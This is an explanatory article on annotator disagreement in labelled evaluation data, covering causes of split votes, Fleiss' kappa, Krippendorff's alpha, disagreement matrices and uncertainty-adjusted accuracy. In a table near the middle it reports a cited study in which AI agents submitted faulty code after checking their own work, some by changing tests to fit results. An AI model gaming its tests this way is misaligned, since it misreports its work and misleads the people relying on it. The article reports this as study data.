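# Annotator disagreement in evaluation data: excluding contested items, adding an "uncertain" class, or using soft labels

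## Why annotators disagree, and how a test set hides it

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. Examples include spam filters and models that look for tumours in X-rays or check a chatbot's answers for harmful content. Developers usually measure a classifier by running it on a test set, a collection of items that people have already labelled, and counting how often its labels match the people's labels. But the people often disagree with each other, and how developers handle the disputed items changes what the classifier's score means.

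### From votes to a score

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels, the oldest from 1972, and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They found that most projects go through the same stages. A team selects the items, writes a guideline that defines the categories, and recruits annotators, who may be experts or paid crowd workers (some teams now also use language models). It then checks the quality of the labels, most often by measuring how much the annotators agree, and settles on a label for each item.

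Several annotators usually label the same item. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, mention two well-known cases, with ten annotators per item for a tool that scores online comments for toxicity and five for a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A label's vote share is the fraction of an item's annotators who chose it, and the majority label is the one that most of them chose. Teams commonly use the majority label as the reference label for scoring a classifier. Accuracy is then the share of items on which the classifier's answer matches the reference label.

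Under majority voting, a 2-1 vote and a 3-0 vote produce the same reference label. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each one as sexist or not. The annotators split on 34.1% of the comments. By majority vote, 42.3% of the comments were sexist, but more than four in ten of those had one dissenting vote. A test set that stores only the majority label doesn't record these splits. Several researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but still had to produce a single label because the next step of their project required one.

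A small invented data set makes the loss easier to follow. Three annotators label 100 chatbot answers harmful or harmless, with these votes:

| Votes | Number of answers | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 3-0 harmful | 20 | harmful |
| 2-1 harmful | 10 | harmful |
| 2-1 harmless | 10 | harmless |
| 3-0 harmless | 60 | harmless |

The 20 answers with a 2-1 vote are contested items, and the other 80 are unanimous. A classifier labels the same 100 answers. It matches the majority on 76 of the 80 unanimous items and 12 of the 20 contested ones, so its accuracy is 88%.

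That makes 12 errors, eight of them on contested items. Since there are only two labels, the classifier gave the same answer as one of the three annotators in each of those eight cases. Whether it was really wrong depends on why the annotators split.

### Four causes of a split vote

The simplest cause of disagreement is a slip. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth as true on one occasion and false on the next. Tiredness can cause slips, and so can shortcuts such as judging the tone of a text by its keywords. Estimates of how often annotators contradict themselves vary a lot. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a rate of around 25% across four language tasks. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators, who had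 to pass regular checks, repeated their earlier label on 93.4% of the comments they saw twice. Some contradictions may not be slips, because an annotator who finds an item borderline may in good faith label it differently a month later.

An unclear guideline will make even careful annotators disagree. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", where "Berlin" could count as a place or an organisation. Unless the guideline covers cities that stand for governments, each annotator has to make up a rule.

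Sometimes annotators disagree because an item contains too little information, even though the guideline is fine. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, a study of offensive language on Twitter, give the example of a tweet that ends with "a farce in three parts:", cut off from the rest of its thread. Annotators can't tell whether the author went on to insult anyone. Harvey and colleagues call such cases "impossibility" and distinguish them from gaps in the guideline, because rewriting the guideline can't supply the missing text.

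Finally, annotators may understand both the guideline and the item and still disagree because their values differ. Sandri and colleagues quote a tweet that swears about the coming second wave of covid-19. Some people take offence at the swear word, while others no longer do.

How much each cause contributes depends heavily on the task. In Sandri and colleagues' study, a linguist assigned a cause to each of 2,574 tweets for which five crowd workers had disagreed about whether the text was offensive. Subjectivity, their term for differences in values and background, was the main cause for 1,699 tweets (66%). Sarcasm, metaphor and other ambiguous wording accounted for 503, missing information for 360, and carelessness for only 12, but strict quality control had already removed the worst annotators.

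Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, found a different mix of reasons for disagreement in a less emotional task. Their annotators named the unstated link between two neighbouring passages, such as a cause or a contrast. The researchers examined 300 labels by hand, three for each of 100 items, and found that 35% matched at least one other annotator's label. They attributed 31% to ambiguity, which included missing context and personal preference, 15% to the mental effort the items demanded, 11% to error and 8% to the design of the task. Error made up a much larger share here than among the tweets.

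Both sets of figures rest on a researcher's guess about why an annotator chose a label. A second linguist who reviewed 200 of the tweets agreed only moderately with the first, and about 40% of all the tweets fitted more than one cause. So the broad ranking within each study is probably more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

Because many split votes come from something other than carelessness, Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible. She objects to the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. Her term excludes errors, and she considers separating them from real variation an important and neglected problem.

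### A study of safety annotators

Real data sets contain chatbot answers like those in the invented one. AI developers write safety policies that define harmful outputs, and annotators apply them to thousands of examples. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) sort the resulting disagreements into three kinds in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. In an operational failure, the annotator misunderstands the task or carries it out badly. Policy ambiguity means that the wording leaves room for interpretation. For example, a ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a lesson may quote some. Value pluralism means that annotators hold different views of what harm is. Unlike the four causes above, this scheme groups slips with misunderstandings and has no separate category for items with too little information.

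Asking annotators to explain each label is expensive, and people are often poor judges of their own reasons, so the researchers inferred these reasons from the labels. They listed the features present in each text, such as a mention of a weapon or a refusal by the chatbot. For each annotator, they then trained a small model made of human-readable rules that predict "unsafe" when certain features occur together. They first tested the method on five language models acting as annotators. The rules reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels, so they only approximate how an annotator decides. Using language models as annotators did not remove disagreement either, since any two of the five gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20% of the texts in one safety data set.

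Oesterling and colleagues then studied DICES, a public data set in which 123 people judged the safety of a chatbot's responses in the same 350 conversations. Safety experts had also labelled the conversations, and the researchers looked for rules that fitted an individual annotator but not the experts. Some annotators had marked conversations as unsafe because the *user* said something harmful. This is an operational failure, since the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such responses safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so the researchers count these as policy ambiguity.

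To look for value pluralism, the researchers trained a model on the majority label within each demographic group and compared the rules the models learned. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before steering the talk to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators considered this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. The researchers also compared each group with the majority of all annotators, and for most groups they found rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A test set built from the majority vote labels those conversations safe, so a classifier that flags one is marked wrong.

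The researchers acknowledge that the method has limits. It can identify which annotators disagree about which content, but the reason they disagree is still a matter of interpretation, and the researchers do not claim that belonging to a group causes someone to hold a view. The line between ambiguity and pluralism is also blurry, because clarifying a vague policy often means choosing whose values it will follow.

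### Hidden facts and judgments

The meaning of a dissenting vote also depends on the kind of question. Resnick and colleagues contrast tumours with jokes. A tumour is either present or not, whatever the radiologists think, and a biopsy or later follow-up can confirm which. If three radiologists vote 2-1 that a tumour is present, the vote is imperfect evidence, and the dissenter may be right. No such test can settle whether a joke is funny or offensive, because the answer consists of people's judgments. A 2-1 split over whether a joke is offensive is therefore part of the answer, though a rough one with so few people.

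Chew and colleagues express the difference as a sum. For a question with a hidden fact, they write each label as:

*observed label = true label of the item + difficulty of the item + steady tendencies of the annotator + noise of the moment*

Everything after the true label is error. The Venus slip is momentary noise, while an annotator without medical knowledge who rejects a true claim about vitamin D every time it comes up shows a steady tendency. For questions of judgment, the researchers let the true label differ between annotators, so some of what looked like error becomes legitimate difference.

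For hidden facts, majority voting often helps by cancelling out individual mistakes, but the resulting score can still mislead. Suppose the majority label is wrong on 10 of 100 scans. A perfect classifier will score 90%. So will a classifier that repeats all 10 of the annotators' errors and makes 10 of its own on the other scans, even though it is right on only 80. Resnick and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue that the score is not enough to work out the true accuracy without knowing how the classifier's errors relate to the annotators' errors. Even unanimous labels can be wrong because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way.

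Many questions can be treated either way. A social media platform may hold that its detailed rules determine whether a post is "dehumanising", in which case a split vote just means the post is hard to judge. Or it may treat a post as somewhat dehumanising if 60% of annotators think so and very dehumanising if 90% do. The same choice arises in judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Paul Röttger and colleagues urge dataset creators to make this choice explicitly, by either encouraging or discouraging annotators' use of their own judgment.

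Annotators can disagree even on questions that seem to have a single true answer. Plank gives "Does this image contain a bird?" as an example of such a question, but *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites image-labelling research in which annotators disagreed over, among other things, whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

### Three treatments

Instead of relying on the majority label alone, a team can treat contested items in three main ways. It can exclude them from the test set before scoring. It can give them a third label, "cannot tell"; Sandri and colleagues describe a collection of tweets, labelled for sentiment, whose creators proposed calling this class "complicated". Or it can use soft labels, which keep every item and replace the single label with the vote shares, so a chatbot answer with a 2-1 vote for harmful has a reference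 of two-thirds harmful and one-third harmless.

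## Fleiss' kappa and the disagreement matrix

Before a team decides how to treat contested items, it needs to know how common they are and which categories they fall between. Most teams start with an agreement coefficient, a single number for how consistently the annotators labelled the items. In language research, this practice owes much to Carletta's *Assessing Agreement on Classification Tasks* (1996). Researchers were then using several measures that were hard to interpret or compare, and Carletta urged them to adopt the kappa statistic from content analysis, which studies texts by sorting them into categories. Fleiss' kappa, the version Joseph Fleiss published in 1971, works for any fixed number of annotators per item.

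### Computing kappa

The calculation starts with pairs of annotators. Three annotators form three pairs. After a 3-0 vote all three pairs agree, so the agreement on that item is 1. After a 2-1 vote only one pair agrees, because the dissenter differs from both of the others, and the agreement is 1/3. For any number of annotators *n*, the formula is

*agreement on an item = sum over the categories of v × (v − 1), divided by n × (n − 1)*

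where *v* is the number of votes a category received. A 4-1 vote among five annotators gives (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6.

Next comes the average over all items. In the invented set of 100 chatbot answers, 80 items are unanimous and 20 have a 2-1 vote:

*mean agreement = (80 × 1 + 20 × 1/3) / 100 = 0.867*

So if we pick an item and two of its annotators at random, there is an 86.7% chance that they gave it the same label.

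Some of that agreement would arise even if the annotators never looked at the answers. To estimate how much, Fleiss' kappa uses the totals for each category. The annotators cast 300 votes. Of these, 90 were for harmful (60 on the unanimous items, 20 on those with a harmful majority and 10 lone dissents) and 210 were for harmless. Now imagine annotators who guess, choosing "harmful" 30% of the time and "harmless" 70% of the time. Two of them will agree with this probability:

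*chance agreement = 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58*

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

*kappa = (mean agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.867 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.68*

The annotators' agreement exceeded chance by 0.287, out of a possible 0.42. A kappa of 1 means they agreed on everything, 0 means they agreed no more than expected by chance, and a negative value means they agreed less than that.

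Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons for correcting agreement for chance. First, raw agreement depends on the number of categories. Two annotators who guess evenly will agree half the time with two categories but only a third of the time with three. Second, raw agreement depends on how common each category is. If 95% of items belong to one category and both annotators guess at that rate, they will agree on about 90.5% of items, so annotators who agree on 90% have done worse than chance.

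### Rare categories lower kappa

Suppose the team draws another 100 answers from ordinary traffic, where harmful ones are rare. The annotators vote 3-0 harmless on 94 answers, 3-0 harmful on two and 2-1 harmless on four. Only four items are contested, compared with 20 in the first set, and mean agreement rises to 0.973. But only 10 of the 300 votes are for harmful, so chance agreement rises to 0.936. Kappa is (0.9733 − 0.9356) / (1 − 0.9356) = 0.59, lower than in the first set.

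With real labels, Fleiss' kappa often differs widely between categories that have similar raw agreement. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators sorted 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. They disagreed on eight records about whether a court or the police had intervened, and on nine about whether the response included protections against conflicts of interest. Raw agreement was almost the same, at 0.973 and 0.970, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.910 for the court category and 0.167 for conflicts of interest. The annotators agreed on assigning the court category to 50 records, but on assigning the conflict-of-interest category to only one.

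Fleiss' kappa can be near zero even when judges almost always agree, if nearly all their votes go to one category. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) had five judges label several collections of requests for malicious code. In four collections, the judges put almost every request in the same category, and kappa was near zero or slightly negative. If every vote goes to one category, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, because the formula becomes 0 divided by 0.

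Many writers call this a paradox. Artstein and Poesio think kappa should be low here, because a test of reliability should show whether annotators can tell the categories apart. When nearly everything is harmless, annotators can agree by labelling everything harmless without reading it, so the test should show whether they recognise the rare cases. In the second set, six of the 10 votes for harmful were on the two unanimous items, and the other four were lone votes. So if one annotator calls an answer harmful, another annotator of the same answer agrees 60% of the time. That is almost equal to the kappa of 0.59, and Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that the two numbers are always close when one category is rare and disagreements are few.

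The news study *BAIT* (2026) shows how few cases kappa can depend on. Two annotators searched 50 articles for passages that trigger cognitive biases in readers. For the rarest trigger, the bandwagon effect, they agreed on 45 articles, but Cohen's kappa, a version for two annotators, was only 0.23. One annotator marked three articles and the other marked four, so their five disagreements leave only one article that both marked.

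Kappa is also unstable when a category is rare. If one annotator had dissented on one of the two unanimously harmful answers in the second invented set, kappa would have dropped from 0.59 to 0.43. The same change in the first set would have lowered it only from 0.68 to 0.66. This is one reason *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, considers confidence intervals essential. A team can get one by resampling. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), a study of aviation safety reports, drew 10,000 random samples from its 232 reports and recomputed kappa for each. Kappa for whether a report mentioned a human factor was 0.772, with a 95% interval from 0.704 to 0.834.

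A rare category does not always have a low kappa, though. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) reports kappa for each category next to its prevalence, meaning how often annotators used it. The paper covers 249 runs in which an AI agent submitted faulty engineering code after checking its own work. Three language models, acting as annotators, decided which of six checking failures each run showed. The last column in this table is calculated from the other two by inverting the kappa formula.

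| Failure | Share of judgments that found it | Fleiss' kappa | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few situations | 68.1% | 0.612 | 0.83 |
| Checks are too general | 66.1% | 0.665 | 0.85 |
| Tests share an unchecked assumption or error with the code | 23.4% | 0.731 | 0.90 |
| Agent changes the test to fit the result | 10.0% | 0.718 | 0.95 |
| Agent edits the code after testing it | 4.7% | 0.880 | 0.99 |
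| Tests are too lenient to catch errors | 3.1% | 0.551 | 0.97 |

The two rarest failures have the highest and the lowest kappa. This is probably because a log of the run shows whether an agent edited its code after the last test, while deciding that a test is too lenient takes judgment. From mean agreement alone, the models would seem to have found lenient tests easier to judge than almost anything else. A prevalence of 3.1% is only 23 of the 747 judgments, so a few different answers would have changed that kappa a lot.

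Some researchers prefer the statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1, which James lists as less sensitive to imbalance than kappa. AC1 keeps the kappa formula but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories it uses 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of votes for one of them. For the second invented set, chance agreement is then 0.064 instead of 0.936, and AC1 is 0.97. However, *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that AC1 can be well above zero for annotators who label at random. Three annotators who marked 3.3% of answers harmful without reading them would have an AC1 of about 0.93.

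*Multi-Label Agreement* recommends reporting each label's prevalence, the agreement on its presence and the agreement on its absence. In the second invented set, agreement is 60% for harmful and 99% for harmless. These two percentages are easier to interpret than any coefficient, and a reader can see from them that the annotators only have trouble with harmful answers.

### Where the disagreements fall

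With more than two categories, it also matters which ones annotators mix up. Suppose three annotators label a chatbot's responses to 120 dangerous requests as "complies", "partly complies" or "refuses". In one possible set of results, set X, they are unanimous on 90 items (25 "complies", 25 "partly complies" and 40 "refuses"). The other 30 items split 2-1 between "complies" and "partly complies", with each label in the majority on 15. In another, set Y, they are also unanimous on 90 items, but with 30 in each category. The other 30 items split 2-1, with ten splits for each of the three pairs of categories and each label in a pair in the majority on five.

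Each category receives a third of the votes in both sets, so chance agreement is 1/3. Mean agreement is (90 + 30 × 1/3) / 120 = 0.833. Kappa is therefore (0.833 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.75 for both sets, even though the annotators of X never disagreed about whether the chatbot refused.

A disagreement matrix makes the difference visible. It counts, for each pair of categories, how often two annotators gave those two labels to the same item. Every item contributes three pairs. A unanimous "complies" adds three to the cell where "complies" meets itself. A 2-1 vote for "complies" over "partly complies" adds one to that cell and two to the cell where the categories meet. In set X, the "complies" cell is therefore 25 × 3 + 15 = 90. This is the whole matrix for set X:

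| Set X | complies | partly complies | refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **complies** | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| **partly complies** | | 90 | 0 |
| **refuses** | | | 120 |

And for set Y:

| Set Y | complies | partly complies | refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **complies** | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| **partly complies** | | 100 | 20 |
| **refuses** | | | 100 |

Each matrix contains 360 pairs of labels. The two labels match in the 300 pairs on the diagonal, so mean agreement is 300/360 = 0.833. The other 60 pairs are disagreements, and kappa depends only on how many there are, not on which cells they fall in. Krippendorff, whose coefficient comes up below, calls almost the same table a "coincidence matrix".

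The team can use the matrix to decide what to do next. In set X, they could rewrite the part of the guideline that separates full from partial compliance. If the evaluation only needs to measure how often the chatbot refuses, they could instead merge "complies" and "partly complies", which would make every item in X unanimous and raise kappa to 1.0. In set Y, the same merger removes only the ten splits between those two categories, and chance agreement rises to 0.556 because one category now holds two-thirds of the votes, so kappa stays at 0.75. No merger would help set Y, where the annotators have trouble with every boundary.

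Artstein and Poesio describe a study by Jean Véronis in which annotators chose among the dictionary senses of each noun. Kappa was around 0.45, and it rose to 0.86 after Véronis grouped senses that annotators tended to confuse. Artstein and Poesio caution that merging categories afterwards isn't the same as running a new study with fewer categories, since people may label differently when they have fewer options. Merging can also remove the distinction the test was meant to measure. For example, a kappa of 1.0 on "refuses or not" doesn't help a developer who wants to know how often its chatbot gives partial help with dangerous requests.

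Teams can also compute kappa for one category at a time by turning the labels into a yes/no question. For "complies" in set X, 30 of the 120 items have a split vote on whether the chatbot fully complied, so mean agreement is 0.833. A third of the votes are yes, so chance agreement is (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.556 and kappa is 0.625. "Partly complies" also gets 0.625, and "refuses" gets 1.0. In set Y, only 20 items have a split vote on any one of these questions, and all three categories get 0.75. The per-category kappas can show that X has one reliable category and two weaker ones, but only the matrix shows that annotators confuse the two weaker ones with each other.

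Kappa can differ widely between categories in the same data set. In the aviation study, it ranged from 0.456 for environmental factors to 0.858 for technical ones. A team that used only the technical labels could rely on them far more than they would expect from the overall kappa.

### Which annotators disagree

The disagreement matrix does not show which annotator cast each vote. Suppose annotator C dissented on all 20 contested items in the original set of 100. Annotators A and B then agree on all 100 items, and each agrees with C on 80. If the three had taken turns dissenting, every pair would agree on about 87. Fleiss' kappa is 0.68 and the disagreement matrix is the same in both cases, but in the first case the team should talk to C.

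To spot this, a team needs a table for each pair of annotators, with one person's labels in the rows and the other's in the columns. González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement*, give a small example from a literature review, in which two of the researchers decided whether each of 15 studies should go forward for analysis:

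| | Researcher 1: yes | Researcher 1: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Researcher 2: yes** | 4 | 5 |
| **Researcher 2: no** | 0 | 6 |

In all five disagreements, researcher 2 accepted a study that researcher 1 rejected. This looks like a difference in strictness, which the researchers might settle by discussing the selection rules. A disagreement matrix would show only five yes–no pairs.

Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled votes, which gives 0.32 in this example. With two annotators, it is the same as an older coefficient, Scott's pi. Cohen's kappa uses each person's own rate of saying yes, which gives 0.39. Cohen's is higher because two people with different habits would agree less often by guessing, so the same raw agreement counts for more. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when the aim is to learn whether other annotators would produce similar labels, because a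 difference in habits is then part of the problem. They also note that the gap shrinks as the number of annotators grows. In one of their experiments, with 18 annotators, it never went beyond the third decimal place.

Annotators can differ most in how they use labels that let them avoid a substantive choice. In *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026), two people labelled 104 app reviews on several dimensions, and on two of those dimensions one person chose "not applicable" much more often than the other. The paper therefore interprets kappa together with the raw agreement, the category frequencies and the reasons for the disagreements. A "cannot tell" option calls for the same caution because it can raise or lower kappa, depending on whether annotators use it for the same items.

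### Missing labels and ordered categories

Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every item, and it treats all disagreements as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha drops both restrictions. It compares disagreement rather than agreement:

*alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance*

When no labels are missing and the categories have no order, alpha is nearly identical to Fleiss' kappa. In the set of 100 answers, alpha is 0.684 and kappa is 0.683, and the difference comes from a correction for sample size. If annotators skipped some items, alpha uses the pairs of labels that exist and excludes items with only one label.

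For ordered categories, the team also chooses a distance between each pair of labels. One common choice is to number the categories and square the difference. With "complies" as 1, "partly complies" as 2 and "refuses" as 3, a disagreement between neighbouring categories counts 1, and a disagreement between "complies" and "refuses" counts 4. Under this rule, set Y still has an alpha of 0.75, but set X's alpha rises to 0.88 because its annotators only confused neighbouring categories.

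The drawback is that the result depends on the distances chosen. If a two-step disagreement counts 2 instead of 4, set X gets 0.81. Artstein and Poesio found a much larger effect when they asked people to mark the stretch of dialogue that a word like "that" referred to. They measured the distance between two answers in several reasonable ways, and alpha for the same answers ranged from 0.122 to 0.998. An alpha with custom distances is useful for comparing two versions of a guideline if the distances stay the same, but comparing it with an alpha from a different project is of little use.

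### How high is high enough?

Researchers usually judge a kappa against a customary scale. The best known comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything above that almost perfect. They offered no evidence for the boundaries. Language researchers have more often followed a stricter rule from Krippendorff, under which 0.8 is good and 0.67 to 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. Krippendorff later described 0.8 as "a pretty low standard". The original set of 100 answers, with its kappa of 0.68, is "substantial" on the first scale and just high enough for tentative conclusions on the second.

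*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) is the most direct challenge to the 0.8 rule. Reidsma and Carletta trace the rule to a remark by Krippendorff about content analysis, where researchers use labels to look for correlations between two variables. He observed that these correlations tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. Classifier developers instead use labels for training and testing, so Reidsma and Carletta asked how disagreement affects those uses.

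They simulated the data because nobody knows the true labels of real data. They generated 3,000 items, each with a feature and a true label from five categories, then produced imperfect "human" labels in two ways. Some simulated annotators made random mistakes, and others overused one label. They varied the number of mistakes to cover kappa values from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the imperfectly labelled items and scored it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the imperfect labels, as a real developer would, and once against the true ones.

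When the annotators' mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the human ones, even at low kappa. Random mistakes contain no pattern to learn, so the network largely ignored them, but mistakes in the test labels caused some of its correct answers to be counted as wrong. When the annotators overused a label, the network learned to overuse it too. At low kappa, this inflated its score against the human labels, because the network and the annotators made the same mistake on the same items. The kappa below which this happened depended on how strongly the feature predicted the true label. With a very strong link, it was about 0.55. With a moderate or strong link, the inflation occurred even at values that most researchers accept, and with a weak link it could occur even above 0.8.

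This was one simulation with one simple feature, though the results hardly changed with a different data set size or with alpha instead of kappa. The inflation also depends on the network having learned from the same annotators who supplied the test labels. A classifier trained on other annotators' labels would benefit only if it shared the test annotators' habit, which could easily happen. If tired annotators mark every answer that contains the word "bomb" as harmful, a crude keyword filter will score well against their labels.

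Reidsma and Carletta conclude that teams should spend less effort measuring the amount of disagreement and more effort finding patterns in it. One test they propose uses only the items on which two annotators disagreed. If the disagreements are random, one annotator's label on these items should not help predict the other's. The test needs at least three categories, because with two, one annotator's label on a contested item always determines the other's. For a harmful/harmless task, a team would instead have to compare how often each annotator uses each label, or check whether contested items cluster around particular topics.

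Artstein and Poesio accept the simulation's results but still want a minimum level of agreement. They think reliability should be measured to check that the guideline captures something real, which a classifier's ability to learn the labels doesn't establish. In their own projects, the labels were of reasonable quality only when the coefficient was above 0.8. But they doubt that one cut-off suits every purpose, since some useful data sets have only reached 0.7. They also ask researchers to publish a table of agreements and disagreements alongside the coefficient. Sets X and Y illustrate why this table is useful. Both have a kappa of 0.75, so any scale would rate them the same, but X needs one change to the guideline and Y may need a new guideline.

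Some researchers also treat human agreement as the best score a classifier could achieve. *BAIT* uses the agreement between its two annotators, an average kappa of 0.53 over nine categories, as the practical ceiling for the task. James cites work by Richie and colleagues that advises against using agreement as a hard ceiling. In the invented set, for example, pairs of annotators agree on 86.7% of answers on average, but the classifier from the previous section matches the majority label on 88%. A majority of three cancels some individual mistakes, so a classifier can agree with it more often than two people agree with each other.

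### Right labels and items to drop

A high kappa is evidence that annotators apply a guideline consistently, but they may all be wrong. If we swapped the harmful and harmless labels in the set of 100 answers, kappa would still be 0.68. James notes that a crude or biased guideline can produce high agreement, because simple rules are easy to follow. To check whether labels are right, a team needs evidence from outside the votes, such as an expert review of a sample.

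Kappa can't help a team choose which items to drop either, because it measures agreement across the whole set. Agreement on single items doesn't help, since it is 1/3 for all 20 contested answers, whether the dissenter made a mistake, the guideline was vague or the annotators' values differed. Dropping all 20 would raise kappa to 1.0 because only unanimous items would remain, so the increase would not be evidence that the labels had improved. Three other annotators might also have split on different answers.

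## How many labels per item show real disagreement

The people who label an item are a small sample of everyone who might have labelled it. Whether people really disagree about the item depends on the vote share that a very large number of annotators would produce, but a team sees only the share among the few who happened to label it.

### What three votes miss

Suppose one in five of all possible annotators would call a certain chatbot answer harmless, and the rest would call it harmful. Three randomly chosen annotators all say "harmful" with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all say "harmless" with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. So they are unanimous 52% of the time, and the team then has no sign that a fifth of people would object. In general,

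*chance of a unanimous vote = (1 − d)ⁿ + dⁿ*

where *d* is the share of possible annotators who would dissent and *n* is the number of labels.

| Share who would dissent | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 1 in 5 | 52% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 2 in 5 | 28% | 9% | under 1% | under 1% |

The first row shows the opposite problem. If only one person in 20 would dissent, the item is fairly clear and the dissent may be a slip, but the vote still splits 14% of the time with three labels and 40% of the time with ten. A team that treats any dissent as real disagreement will therefore flag a growing share of clear items as it collects more labels per item.

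Extra labels help if the team judges disagreement by the share of dissenting votes. With three labels, a 2-1 split occurs on 48% of items where one in five annotators would dissent and on 14% of items where one in 20 would. With 20 labels, requiring at least three dissenters picks out 79% of the first group and 8% of the second. With 50 labels and at least six dissenters, the figures are 95% and 4%.

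The 20 contested answers in the invented set could reflect very different patterns of disagreement. Suppose one annotator in 20 would dissent on each of 83 clear answers, and one in five on each of the other 17 of the 100. We would expect three annotators to split on about 12 of the clear answers and eight of the disputed ones. Excluding the contested items would then remove 12 clear answers and leave nine disputed ones in the set. But we would also expect about 20 splits if all annotators agreed on 73 answers and were evenly divided on the other 27. Every contested answer would then be disputed, and only about seven disputed answers would be hidden among the unanimous ones.

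Mean agreement, which is used to calculate Fleiss' kappa, is about 87% in both cases. Three labels per item can give a decent estimate of how much annotators disagree across a whole set, but they are little help in identifying which items the annotators disagree on.

A small sample can also get the majority wrong. If 40% of people would choose the minority label, that label wins a vote among three annotators 35% of the time. With five annotators, it still wins 32% of the time.

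### Annotation uncertainty and inherent uncertainty

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, distinguish two reasons why a reference label may be in doubt. Annotation uncertainty comes from having too few labels or unreliable ones, so a team can reduce it by collecting more or better labels. Inherent uncertainty comes from the item itself. For example, if a photo doesn't show enough to tell two skin conditions apart, dermatologists will stay divided however many of them look at it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, cited by Bazaid and Zubiaga, studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings.

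Stutz and colleagues use an item's votes to infer a probability distribution over its true label probabilities (which they call plausibilities), instead of treating the majority label as known. They draw many samples from this distribution, each a possible set of label probabilities, and record the most probable label in each. The item's annotation certainty is the share of samples that have the most common top label. To score a classifier, they compute its accuracy against the top labels in each sample and average the results.

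We can apply a simple version of this to the invented set by assuming that every vote share from 0 to 1 is equally likely before anyone votes. The majority label then ranks first in 94% of samples after a 3-0 vote, but in only 69% after a 2-1 vote. A 20-10 vote has the same vote share as a 2-1 vote, but its majority label ranks first in 96% of samples. The additional labels remove most of the annotation uncertainty, but the inherent uncertainty remains because a third of the annotators disagree with the rest.

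The classifier from the first section matched the majority on 76 of the 80 unanimous answers and 12 of the 20 contested ones. Its adjusted accuracy is

*(76 × 0.94 + 4 × 0.06 + 12 × 0.69 + 8 × 0.31) / 100 = 82%*

compared with 88% against the majority labels. Nearly all the samples give a score between 76% and 88%.

The 82% depends on the starting assumption. If the team had good reason to believe that most answers are clear, a 3-0 vote would be stronger evidence and the score would fall less. Stutz and colleagues include a similar choice in their method, a "reliability" setting for how much to trust the annotators. Nobody knows its right value, so they report results for a range of values. With unlimited trust, the adjusted accuracy equals the ordinary one, so the ordinary score also rests on an assumption about the annotators, though benchmarks rarely mention it.

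They tested the method on a dermatology data set in which a classifier uses three photos of a patient's skin to choose among 419 conditions. Several dermatologists had each ranked possible diagnoses for every case. Earlier work had combined these rankings by giving a condition one point for first place, half a point for second and so on, and had kept only the condition with the most points.

In one case, six dermatologists mostly hesitated between a hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Which of the two ranked first varied from sample to sample. One classifier had hemangioma but not melanoma among its three best guesses, and another had both. If hemangioma were the only reference label, both classifiers would count as correct. Under one of the two statistical models tried, the first classifier's guesses included the top-ranked condition in 70% of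 samples, and the second's included it in all of them. Under the other model, the figures were 52% and 99%.

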